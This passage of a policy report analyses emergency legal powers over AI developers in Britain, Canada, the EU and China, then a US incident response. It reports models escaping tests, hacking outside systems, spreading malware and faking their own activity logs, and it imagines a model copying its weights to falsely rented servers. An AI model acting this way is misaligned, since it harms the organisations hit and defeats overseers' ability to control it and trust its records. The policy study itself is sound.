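Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the British government can make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or if war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes disruption to health services, energy or communications, so an AI-assisted attack on hospitals could qualify. A foreign spy's theft of a model's weights might not qualify, because espionage is neither war nor terrorism.

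The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including seizing or destroying property with or without compensation. A minister could use them to switch off a British data centre or take its servers. The need must be urgent and the measures must be proportionate. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament if both Houses have not approved them by then, but ministers can make new ones. The maximum prison sentence for disobeying them is three months, compared with 20 years under American export law. Ministers did not use the Act even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law.

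The National Security and Investment Act 2021 has heavier penalties and reaches further abroad, but ministers can use it only on a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset, including software and know-how. They can block or unwind the deal, or attach conditions to it. The Act covers a foreign company if it supplies customers in the UK. In July 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and they could block a licence of model weights in much the same way.

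Releasing a dangerous model does not change who owns the developer. A government lawyer might argue that the Act still applies, because under it a person can gain control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, which loosely describes what a business customer buys. But that reading would turn a law about investment into a licensing system for online services, and a court would probably want a clearer sign that Parliament intended this.

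Ministers can also give directions about telecoms vendors under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021. In October 2022 they ordered 35 telecoms companies to remove Huawei equipment from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027. These directions go to network operators, so ministers could use them to keep an AI model out of a telecoms network but not to make its developer withdraw it.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

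The British government's main new proposal is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025. The Bill was not yet law in late November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords would return to the Bill on 7 December.

As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a minister direct a regulated company where this is necessary for national security and proportionate. The maximum fine for disobeying would be £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Regulated companies include operators of essential services, some digital and IT service providers, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would regulate medium and large commercial data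 centres and very large ones that companies run for themselves, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the Bill would cover any company that provides a relevant service in the UK, wherever the company is established.

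In February 2026 a minister rejected AI-specific reporting duties in the Bill because it was "technology-agnostic" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). By August it was still unclear whether a chatbot counted as a "relevant digital service", and Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

Other members wanted an explicit power to shut models down. *Alex Sobel's amendment* would let ministers direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The power was aimed at catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In September Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch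 ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

The government chose to concentrate on investigation. On 12 October, Narayan, the minister for AI, said the government was considering how companies could report near misses and how officials could learn from AI incidents. He said it was also still working out how to respond when AI agents, systems that act on their own, cause serious harm (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). An amendment followed on 19 October, but it left the details to later regulations and consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*).

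Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, make developers run tests, and penalise those that refuse. If a British energy company used an American model, Smith argues, the Bill could cover the model's developer as a critical supplier. Smith objects that ministers introduced such a broad power at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it. The objection is fair, particularly since the power's limits would depend on regulations that do not yet exist. But the power Smith describes would mainly help officials find out what a model can do, and it is unclear whether it would also let them take the model offline.

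### Secret directions about suppliers

In August 2026 the government proposed another power, the "vendor-related direction", adapted from the Huawei law. A senior minister could order companies in sectors such as health, energy, water and transport to stop buying from a supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove its products (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). Ministers could extend the power by regulation to anyone they believe provides essential goods or services in the UK.

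A supplier might never learn of such a direction. Ministers would not have to send the supplier a copy or publicly designate it as a risk, and they could cite national security to deny it a chance to respond. They would normally have to name the company that received the direction, but could forbid that company from discussing the direction. Parliament would get an annual count of directions and of the sectors affected.

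The government says it needs to act before a threat materialises, especially against suppliers with ties to hostile states. Secrecy makes sense while hospitals are removing a product that a foreign intelligence service could sabotage, because a public warning might prompt the sabotage. Secrecy is harder to defend once the product has been removed. An AI developer could lose a whole sector's business because of a mistake about how its model works. A hearing might have corrected that kind of mistake in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

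MPs had already raised concerns about the secrecy of the Bill's original directions. On 10 February the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether some part of Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions, and the minister answered "Yes". Spencer raised it again two weeks later, after the minister wrote to the committee (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). Others think the Bill is too narrow. In November a Lords committee urged ministers to widen the scope of cyber regulation and said the government "appears complacent" (Martin's *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026).

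### Canada's Bill C-8

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-8 in June 2025, after a similar bill died when the parliamentary session ended that January. A House of Commons committee was studying C-8 at the end of 2025. The bill's powers have no effect until Parliament passes it and the government brings them into force.

As introduced, the bill lets the cabinet issue a "cyber security direction" ordering a designated operator to take any measure needed to protect a critical computer system. The list of vital services and systems covers telecommunications, banking, payment clearing, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, and pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders. An operator that disobeys a direction faces penalties of up to C$15 million. Operators may not reveal that they have received a direction except where necessary to comply.

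AI is not on the list. The cabinet could add only services that fall under federal authority, and Canada's constitution leaves much of the regulation of business to the provinces. An AI developer could therefore challenge the addition of AI. The government would probably answer that AI is a federal matter because it is a service that crosses every provincial border and can threaten the banking system.

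The bill also lets the government order telecoms companies to stop using a supplier's products or to stop serving a named person, if necessary to secure the telecommunications system. These orders could help against a model attacking telephone networks, but not against one giving people instructions for making a pathogen.

Christopher Parsons of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab criticised the earlier bill in 2022 for combining broad powers with secret orders. The government can reasonably defend secrecy when an order would reveal an unrepaired weakness to attackers. Its case for keeping an order secret indefinitely is much weaker, since other companies may have the same weakness and need to know about it.

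### Canada's last resort

The Emergencies Act of 1988 covers urgent, temporary crises that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. In a public order emergency, the cabinet can control the use of specified property and make people provide essential services for reasonable pay. The emergency must arise from a threat to Canada's security, such as espionage, sabotage or serious violence for a political purpose. A foreign state's theft of a model could therefore qualify in Canada, though it might not in Britain. The government would still have to show that the theft had created a national emergency.

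The Act's powers are wider in an international emergency, which requires coercion or serious force involving another country. The cabinet can then regulate a whole industry and take over property or services, which in principle could include an AI company's Canadian servers. A public order declaration lasts 30 days and an international one lasts 60, unless the government renews it. Either house of Parliament can revoke a declaration, and people who suffer losses can claim reasonable compensation.

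Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on 14 February 2022, when protesters against Covid-19 rules were blockading central Ottawa and had blocked border crossings. It required banks to freeze protesters' accounts without a court order and told towing companies to remove trucks. It revoked the declaration nine days later.

A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in February 2023, with some reluctance, that the government had met the legal threshold. But in January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision in January 2026. Canadian judges were willing to reject a cabinet's claim of emergency, but the first ruling came 23 months after the emergency had ended. A government that invoked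 the Act against an AI developer would need evidence that ordinary law had failed, and economic disruption alone would probably not be enough.

### A model run from the United States

If the model runs on American servers, none of the three governments can send someone to switch it off. Australia's Act does not treat assets outside the country as critical infrastructure, so the minister would have to direct Australian companies instead, and might order a hospital or a bank to disconnect its systems from the model during an attack. Canada could give banks and telecoms companies the same order if Bill C-8 were in force.

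Britain would have more choices under its Bill. A vendor-related direction could remove an American model from hospitals and power companies. This would resemble the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own systems, but would also reach private industry. If the developer itself fell within the Bill, ministers could threaten it with a fine based on worldwide turnover, which is easier to collect from a company with British offices and customers. The British government also has unusual leverage over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

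None of these orders would stop an attacker in another country from using the model.

The three governments have even less power to keep an American model available. After President Trump refused to exempt Britain from the June 2026 export-control order, a British direction to restore the service would have required Anthropic to do something the US government regarded as a crime.

Much therefore depends on agreement with Washington and the companies. Narayan said Britain had negotiated with both to keep the AI Security Institute's pre-release access to the most powerful models, and that its scientists were testing a version of Google's Gemini 4. Smith worries that tougher powers would make developers slower to serve Britain. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Smith cites, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United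 States. That figure predates the new powers, so it cannot show what effect they would have. But British departments have already used frontier models to find and fix 1,352 weaknesses in their software, according to Narayan, and they would lose some of that help if a developer withheld its models from Britain.

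## Powers over AI developers in the European Union and China

The British Bill would reach AI developers mainly through the hospitals and power companies they supply. The European Union (EU) already has a law, the AI Act of 2024, that applies directly to general-purpose models. Much like EU laws on toys or machinery, it sets rules that the maker must follow to sell a model in Europe, and officials can act if the maker breaks them. China also has product rules for AI, but its security laws oblige every company to help the state.

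### What the European Commission can demand

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate companies, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. It exercises these powers through its AI Office. *Article 88* gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce these duties, so a national regulator worried about a model has to ask the Commission to act.

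The Act places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its servers from attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

*Article 91* of the Act (European Commission online edition) lets the Commission request documents and other information by a deadline it sets. If the answers are not enough, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member-state representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets officials demand the model's weights, access to the servers that host it and every level of access the developer's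 own staff have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did. CAISI, the American testing centre, has no such power.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it aims to retrieve or disable copies that customers already have. Under *Article 101*, a developer that does not comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

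Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal contains no such condition. Read literally, the article makes it easier for the Commission to demand that a company withdraw a dangerous model than that it repair the model's safeguards. A court would probably expect the Commission to explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

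The EU's duty to report incidents covers more than the American state laws do. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Such breaches include the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, which California's law would probably not cover. But officials still depend on the company to report. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software library. The Commission could not yet fine anyone in May,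 although it might argue that the failure to report continued into August.

### How fast the Commission could act

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A prepared Commission could probably order such measures within days.

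The Commission would also need a prima facie finding that the developer had broken the Act, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach. The June 2026 export-control letter, by contrast, did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule. A jailbreak is not in itself a breach, so the Commission would have to argue that the developer had done too little to reduce a systemic risk, and Anthropic would point to its testing before launch. If the developer of a dangerous model had followed every rule, the Commission could not use the interim power.

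A developer could also argue that the Commission had given itself this power. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures. The Commission added them in a regulation about procedure, and EU law does not allow such a regulation to add essential elements to the law it implements. When EU legislators wanted the Commission to have interim powers over online platforms, they wrote them into the Digital Services Act. The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980), in which the EU's Court of Justice let it order interim measures in competition cases even though the governing regulation did not mention them. The Court reasoned that a final decision might otherwise come too late to have any effect. A final decision on a dangerous model might also come too late, and Article 93 already allows withdrawal, so the Commission probably has the better argument, though no court has ruled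 on the question.

The developer has more procedural rights than Anthropic had in June. *Article 94* applies the rights in a 2019 product safety regulation. Officials must normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before they act. In urgent cases they can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order. A fine takes longer, because the Commission must first give the company its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

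### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test of these powers has moved slowly. After disclosing over the summer that their models had broken out of tests, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, but the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

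On 6 December, more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission still had not opened proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

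The main legal obstacle is an exclusion for research. *Article 2*, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, exempts research, testing or development of a model before the developer places it on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power to act on the summer's incidents. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", which makes it hard to apply to a model that nobody has yet sold.

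The Commission answers that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Article 55 supports this reading, because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That word would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but this is of limited help to the Commission because the Act uses the phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and these companies thought they were running simulations.

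The exclusion should not apply to a model that was already on sale in Europe when it escaped. If the company released the model later, the Commission could plausibly argue that the company should have dealt with the risks from the model's development. The Commission's case would be weakest if the company never released the model, and ordering such a model off the market would achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead require restrictions on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

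### Why security powers stay with member states

The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so the AI Act could not give the Commission a general power to direct developers in a security crisis. Article 2 also excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to the public and to an army, the Act covers the civilian business but not the army's use. The Commission can still act against a commercial model that helps people attack hospitals, because the Act's definition of systemic risk includes threats to public security.

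The line between public and national security is hard to draw, according to a post on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog. The Court of Justice held in 2020 that a government does not escape EU law merely by invoking national security, at least when it gives orders to private companies. A member state that made a developer hand over its customers' conversations could therefore still face a challenge under EU privacy law.

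Member states can have broad powers of their own. In France, a 2023 reform of the defence code lets the council of ministers requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter certain serious threats, including present or foreseeable threats to the protection of the population or to activities essential to the life of the nation. The developer Mistral AI has its headquarters in Paris, so ministers could in principle demand its models, its computing power and the work of its engineers. The American Defense Production Act does not extend to engineers' work. The French state would owe compensation for a requisition. It does not appear to have used the power against an AI developer.

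### China's general duties to the state

Chinese officials know who the developers are before an incident occurs. Interim measures of August 2023 require a company to register any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment, before offering the service to the public. Zhang and colleagues describe these measures as China's first comprehensive regulation of generative AI services. The measures in effect create the kind of prior approval that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaims.

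Four other laws give the state wider claims on a company. None of them depends on a breach of AI rules.

| Law | When it applies | What the text allows | What is known of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | At any time, for lawful intelligence work | Require support and cooperation; requisition communications equipment and premises | No publicly confirmed order to an AI developer |
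| Cybersecurity Law (2016, amended 2025) | Security and criminal investigations; major security incidents | Require technical help from network operators; restrict communications in a particular region, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet | No known regional restriction because of AI |
| Emergency Response Law (2007, revised 2024) | Disasters, accidents, epidemics and threats to public order | Requisition equipment, facilities and premises, with compensation | Local governments requisitioned property during the Covid-19 pandemic; no known use against an AI developer |
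| National Defence Mobilisation Law (2010) | After a decision to mobilise because of a threat to national sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Requisition civilian facilities, equipment and materials; control information networks; require adults to perform defence service | No known national mobilisation |

The National Intelligence Law is the Chinese law that most worries foreign governments. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Anyone who obstructs that work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted in serious cases. As written, the law could allow an intelligence agency to demand a developer's model weights or a customer's conversations even when no emergency has been declared.

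Lawyers for the telecoms company Huawei argued in 2018 that Chinese law did not authorise officials to order hidden access to its equipment. They could point to Article 8 of the National Intelligence Law, which requires intelligence agencies to respect companies' lawful rights. Critics replied that a company that received such an order would have no independent court in which to resist it. The critics' argument is stronger, because China's administrative courts cannot hear challenges to acts of state, such as those concerning national defence, and the Communist Party supervises the judges. Public evidence cannot establish whether agencies have made such demands of AI developers. Because of the law's secrecy rule, outsiders would probably not hear of an order, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

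The Mobilisation Law is more drastic but harder to trigger. The standing committee of the national legislature must normally decide on mobilisation, although the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act first if a direct threat requires an immediate response. Local governments can then requisition civilian property when official stocks run short. This plainly covers data centres. Model weights are less clearly covered, because the law refers to facilities, equipment, sites and other materials, much as the old American seizure laws refer to articles and products, but a Chinese developer could not safely rely on that distinction in wartime.

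Officials could use the network-restriction power in China's Cybersecurity Law to cut a region off from a model that was attacking its power stations, but this would also cut off almost everything else online. The government did something similar long before the law existed, when it cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months after riots in July 2009. Officials would have easier ways to stop a single developer.

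Chinese regulators can act against a technology company within days. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review and told Didi to stop registering new users. Two days after that, it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. It fined the company about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in July 2022, and new registrations resumed only in January 2023. The regulator used ordinary regulatory powers and did not need an intelligence order or a mobilisation decree. Officials would probably start with the same powers if a Chinese AI developer alarmed the government.

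### AI in Chinese emergency planning

In February 2025 China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Zhang and colleagues take the plan as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. That reading is reasonable given the other hazards on the list, but the listing does not give officials any new power over AI developers.

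The most detailed guidance comes from TC260, China's national committee on cybersecurity standards. Its September 2025 guidelines sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The guidelines follow the four phases of Chinese emergency management, from prevention to recovery. They are non-binding guidance for companies, but separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, are binding and give most network operators four hours to report a relatively serious incident, compared with 72 hours in New York.

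Zhang and colleagues nevertheless find China's preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped. Existing rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and the paper recommends requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and plan their response if a model crosses a danger threshold. Some testing already happens. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute reported that it had evaluated fifteen Chinese code-writing models and found two to be high risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. The Chinese government can compel a developer to do almost anything in an emergency, but it may not know in time which model is dangerous or what to order.

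### Who can reach a foreign developer

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Commission can therefore order an American developer to withdraw a model from Europe and fine the developer if it refuses. As with the British powers, such an order would leave the model running for users elsewhere.

Closing a market can still persuade a company to change its product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and letting users object to the use of their data for training. These changes were easy to make, and keeping the Italian market was worth the effort. A developer might respond differently if the Commission wanted it to retrain its best model.

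China has less of this leverage over American developers because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China. The 2023 measures let the internet regulator have foreign AI services blocked if they break Chinese rules, but this does not threaten companies that have no customers there.

A developer's home government has much more power over it than foreign governments do. The US government can threaten Anthropic's executives with prison, and the Chinese government can order DeepSeek to hand over its weights. The EU, China and the UK could not have made Anthropic restore Fable 5 in June 2026. Only the home government has a good chance of stopping the release of an open model. The Chinese government could forbid Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2.7, from publishing the weights of its next model. After publication, the European Commission could still tell European companies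 to stop offering the model, but it would be too late to contain the weights.

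## A worked incident, the gaps it shows and proposals to fill them

The response to an incident at an American company therefore depends mainly on American law. That law was partly tested in the summer of 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during evaluations.

### The test intrusions

On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Many copies of it were being tested for hacking ability. They got into dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

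OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity on 19 July, more than a week after the break-in began. An OpenAI team had noticed related behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. By 28 July OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and barred its researchers from using it (OpenAI, 2026). It also paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

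The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In one case they reached several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

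A fourth case, from January, became known only in August. Anthropic at first blamed mainly its test set-up, because the models had been told that they had no internet access, but later concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that their targets were real. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta also disclosed incidents.

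### What governments did

The White House was monitoring the Hugging Face case by 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*), but no federal agency publicly ordered OpenAI to do anything. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had taken two Anthropic models offline over a jailbreak that was not known to have harmed anyone. One explanation for the difference is that OpenAI had already stopped the tests and secured the model, so officials had little left to order. Officials had to rely on OpenAI's word for much of what it had done.

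At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a California emergency official, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's reporting law, according to Mission Local. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already explained why. Nobody had been hurt, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the models had deceived OpenAI, but harder to show that the hack demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk. Illinois and New York use the same definition.

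The case for a report grew stronger after Snow spoke. In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception. It was still hard to show an increase in catastrophic risk.

California's attorney general opened an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened another on 10 September, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026)). Mission Local reported that members of Congress had demanded important records from OpenAI with little success.

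The fullest outside account came from METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had given access on terms it set. Their investigation covered 18 days and did not assess whether the company's safeguards and response had been adequate. Other incidents may never become public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who pointed out that companies face less pressure to disclose an incident that stays within their own systems.

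### A copy on rented servers

Officials could face a harder case in which copies of a model are still running. Suppose that at 8 a.m. on a Saturday in January 2027 a California developer calls CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Overnight an unreleased model left its test environment and copied its weights to 60 servers, which it had rented under a false name. One American cloud company owns the 40 servers in Ohio and the 15 in Frankfurt, and a Brazilian hosting firm owns the other five. The copies have hurt nobody so far. Suppose also that Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA) and the law protecting companies that share threat information.

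At hour 1, officials want to know what the model can do and want the servers shut off. Their best tool is a request. The cloud company can suspend all 55 servers within minutes, including those in Germany, because the false name almost certainly breaches its terms. Meanwhile, the FBI can send the company a letter under the Stored Communications Act requiring it to preserve the account's records for 90 days while agents seek a court order. The letter does not need a judge's approval, but it does not require the company to hand anything over.

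The White House would probably turn to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced on social media on 4 October 2026. Its job is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, and its members include Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

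Trump did not say what powers the task force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted. An announcement cannot give a task force authority over private companies, so any binding order would have to come from an official with statutory authority to issue it. Some members have such authority in their own jobs. Ferguson's agency can take a company to court, and Bessent's department administers sanctions. At hour 1, the task force could help by settling which department leads, but it could also cause delay if every department waited for it to meet.

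By hour 6 the FBI wants to copy what is on the servers and make sure nobody restarts them. The two companies' consent might be enough if agents knew that no person was behind the false name. They cannot know that yet, so they ask a federal judge for a warrant, which the judge can approve by telephone. An American cloud company must generally produce data it controls even if it is stored abroad, so the warrant also covers the data in Frankfurt.

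Probable cause of a crime should be easy to show at hour 6, when a dishonest employee is still a plausible explanation for the copying. It gets harder to show as investigators find evidence that no person intended what happened, so a judge who would sign a warrant on Saturday afternoon might hesitate to sign one on Tuesday.

The warrant does not reach the Brazilian firm. The FBI can contact Brazilian police through the round-the-clock network set up under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Brazil has joined, and the developer can ask the firm directly to switch the servers off. If the firm refuses, a Brazilian court has to decide.

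At hour 24 officials need to ask more questions. Arnold and Llerena give examples: how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar behaviour before, and when it plans to resume testing. If the answers are evasive, Commerce can demand information under section 705 of the DPA, though the company may object that the demand has little to do with the Act's purposes.

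Officials also want the original weights on machines with no internet connection, but no statute clearly lets them order that. The nearest tool is an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export the weights or release them to foreign staff. Commerce would have a better argument than it had in June, because the weights really are abroad, on a server from which a hostile intelligence service might take them. The letter would not require the company to guard its servers in any particular way. But it would cut off access for foreign engineers whom the company badly needs, and Commerce could offer to restore that access under a licence with security conditions.

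By hour 72 the Brazilian firm has switched off its servers, but a copy has appeared on hacked computers at hospitals in three American states and is disrupting their work. Officials can now ask a judge for a warrant to delete the copy remotely. They can also place an emergency rated order for priority use of a model, perhaps a rival developer's, to find the flaws that let the copy spread.

Their third demand is that the developer withdraw a related model it sells to the public, because engineers have found that this model behaves the same way. No law clearly supports this demand. An export-control letter would cover only foreign users, and a developer that had learned from what happened in June might by now be able to block them without cutting off Americans. Officials would have to ask the developer to withdraw the model voluntarily, perhaps while hinting at what else they could do to the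 company.

| Hour | What officials want | Who decides | Best legal basis | Time to issue | Penalty for refusing | Likely challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts; servers suspended | Developer and cloud company | Request | Minutes | None | None |
| 1 | Account records preserved | FBI | Stored Communications Act letter | Minutes | None specified | Unlikely |
| 6 | Contents of 55 servers | Federal judge | Search warrant | A few hours | Contempt of court | No person committed a crime; conflict with German law |
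| 24 | Answers from the developer | Commerce secretary | DPA, section 705 | Hours | $10,000 and a year in prison | Demand does not serve the Act |
| 24 | Weights kept in the country and away from foreign persons | Commerce secretary | "Is informed" letter | Hours | 20 years in prison and $1 million | No link to military intelligence in a listed country |
| 72 | Copy deleted from hospital computers | Federal judge | Remote-search warrant | A few hours | Not applicable | No person committed a crime |
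| 72 | Priority use of a model | Homeland security secretary | Emergency rated order under the DPA | Hours, plus at least 6 for the company to reply | $10,000 and a year in prison | Company does not supply the service |
| 72 | Related model withdrawn from Americans | President | None clear | – | – | No statute authorises it |

### What the example exposes

Officials learned of the escape only because the developer called. The state laws probably didn't require the developer to report it, at least until the copy started harming patients. Even if the escape had counted as a critical safety incident from the start, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it under New York's law and 15 days under California's.

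Some of their power also came from luck. If all 60 servers had been in Ohio, the danger to Americans would have been the same, but Commerce would have lost its best argument for a letter. An order to secure the weights would have had no good legal basis unless the developer had a federal contract that required it.

No single decision-maker was in charge for all three days. Decisions fell to two companies, a judge, two cabinet secretaries and finally the president. Each had to apply a different test, and none of the tests was based on how dangerous the model was.

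Practising the response to an incident might help. RAND, a research organisation, has run an exercise called *Robot Insurgency*, in which people playing senior US officials responded to a large cyberattack by AI agents. The players did not know at first who or what was behind the attack, and much of their response depended on the answer. The government's powers under American law also depend on it. The government can use sanctions law and perhaps wartime powers if a foreign state is involved, and can justify a warrant if the attacker is a human criminal. None of these powers fits well when a model acts alone inside the United States.

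*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) recommended that the government prepare contingency plans for AI emergencies and hold regular tabletop exercises with companies and nonprofits. From an exercise based on the example above, the FBI would learn whom to call in Brazil, and Commerce could draft its letter in advance. Companies already plan for faster decisions. Since July, OpenAI has expected its staff to pause the relevant activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

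Exercises cannot supply a missing power, however, and several people have proposed new ones.

### Notice within 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) contains the most complete design for an incident regime. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, giving a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One claim in the case might be that the model cannot help someone with no cybersecurity training find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident.

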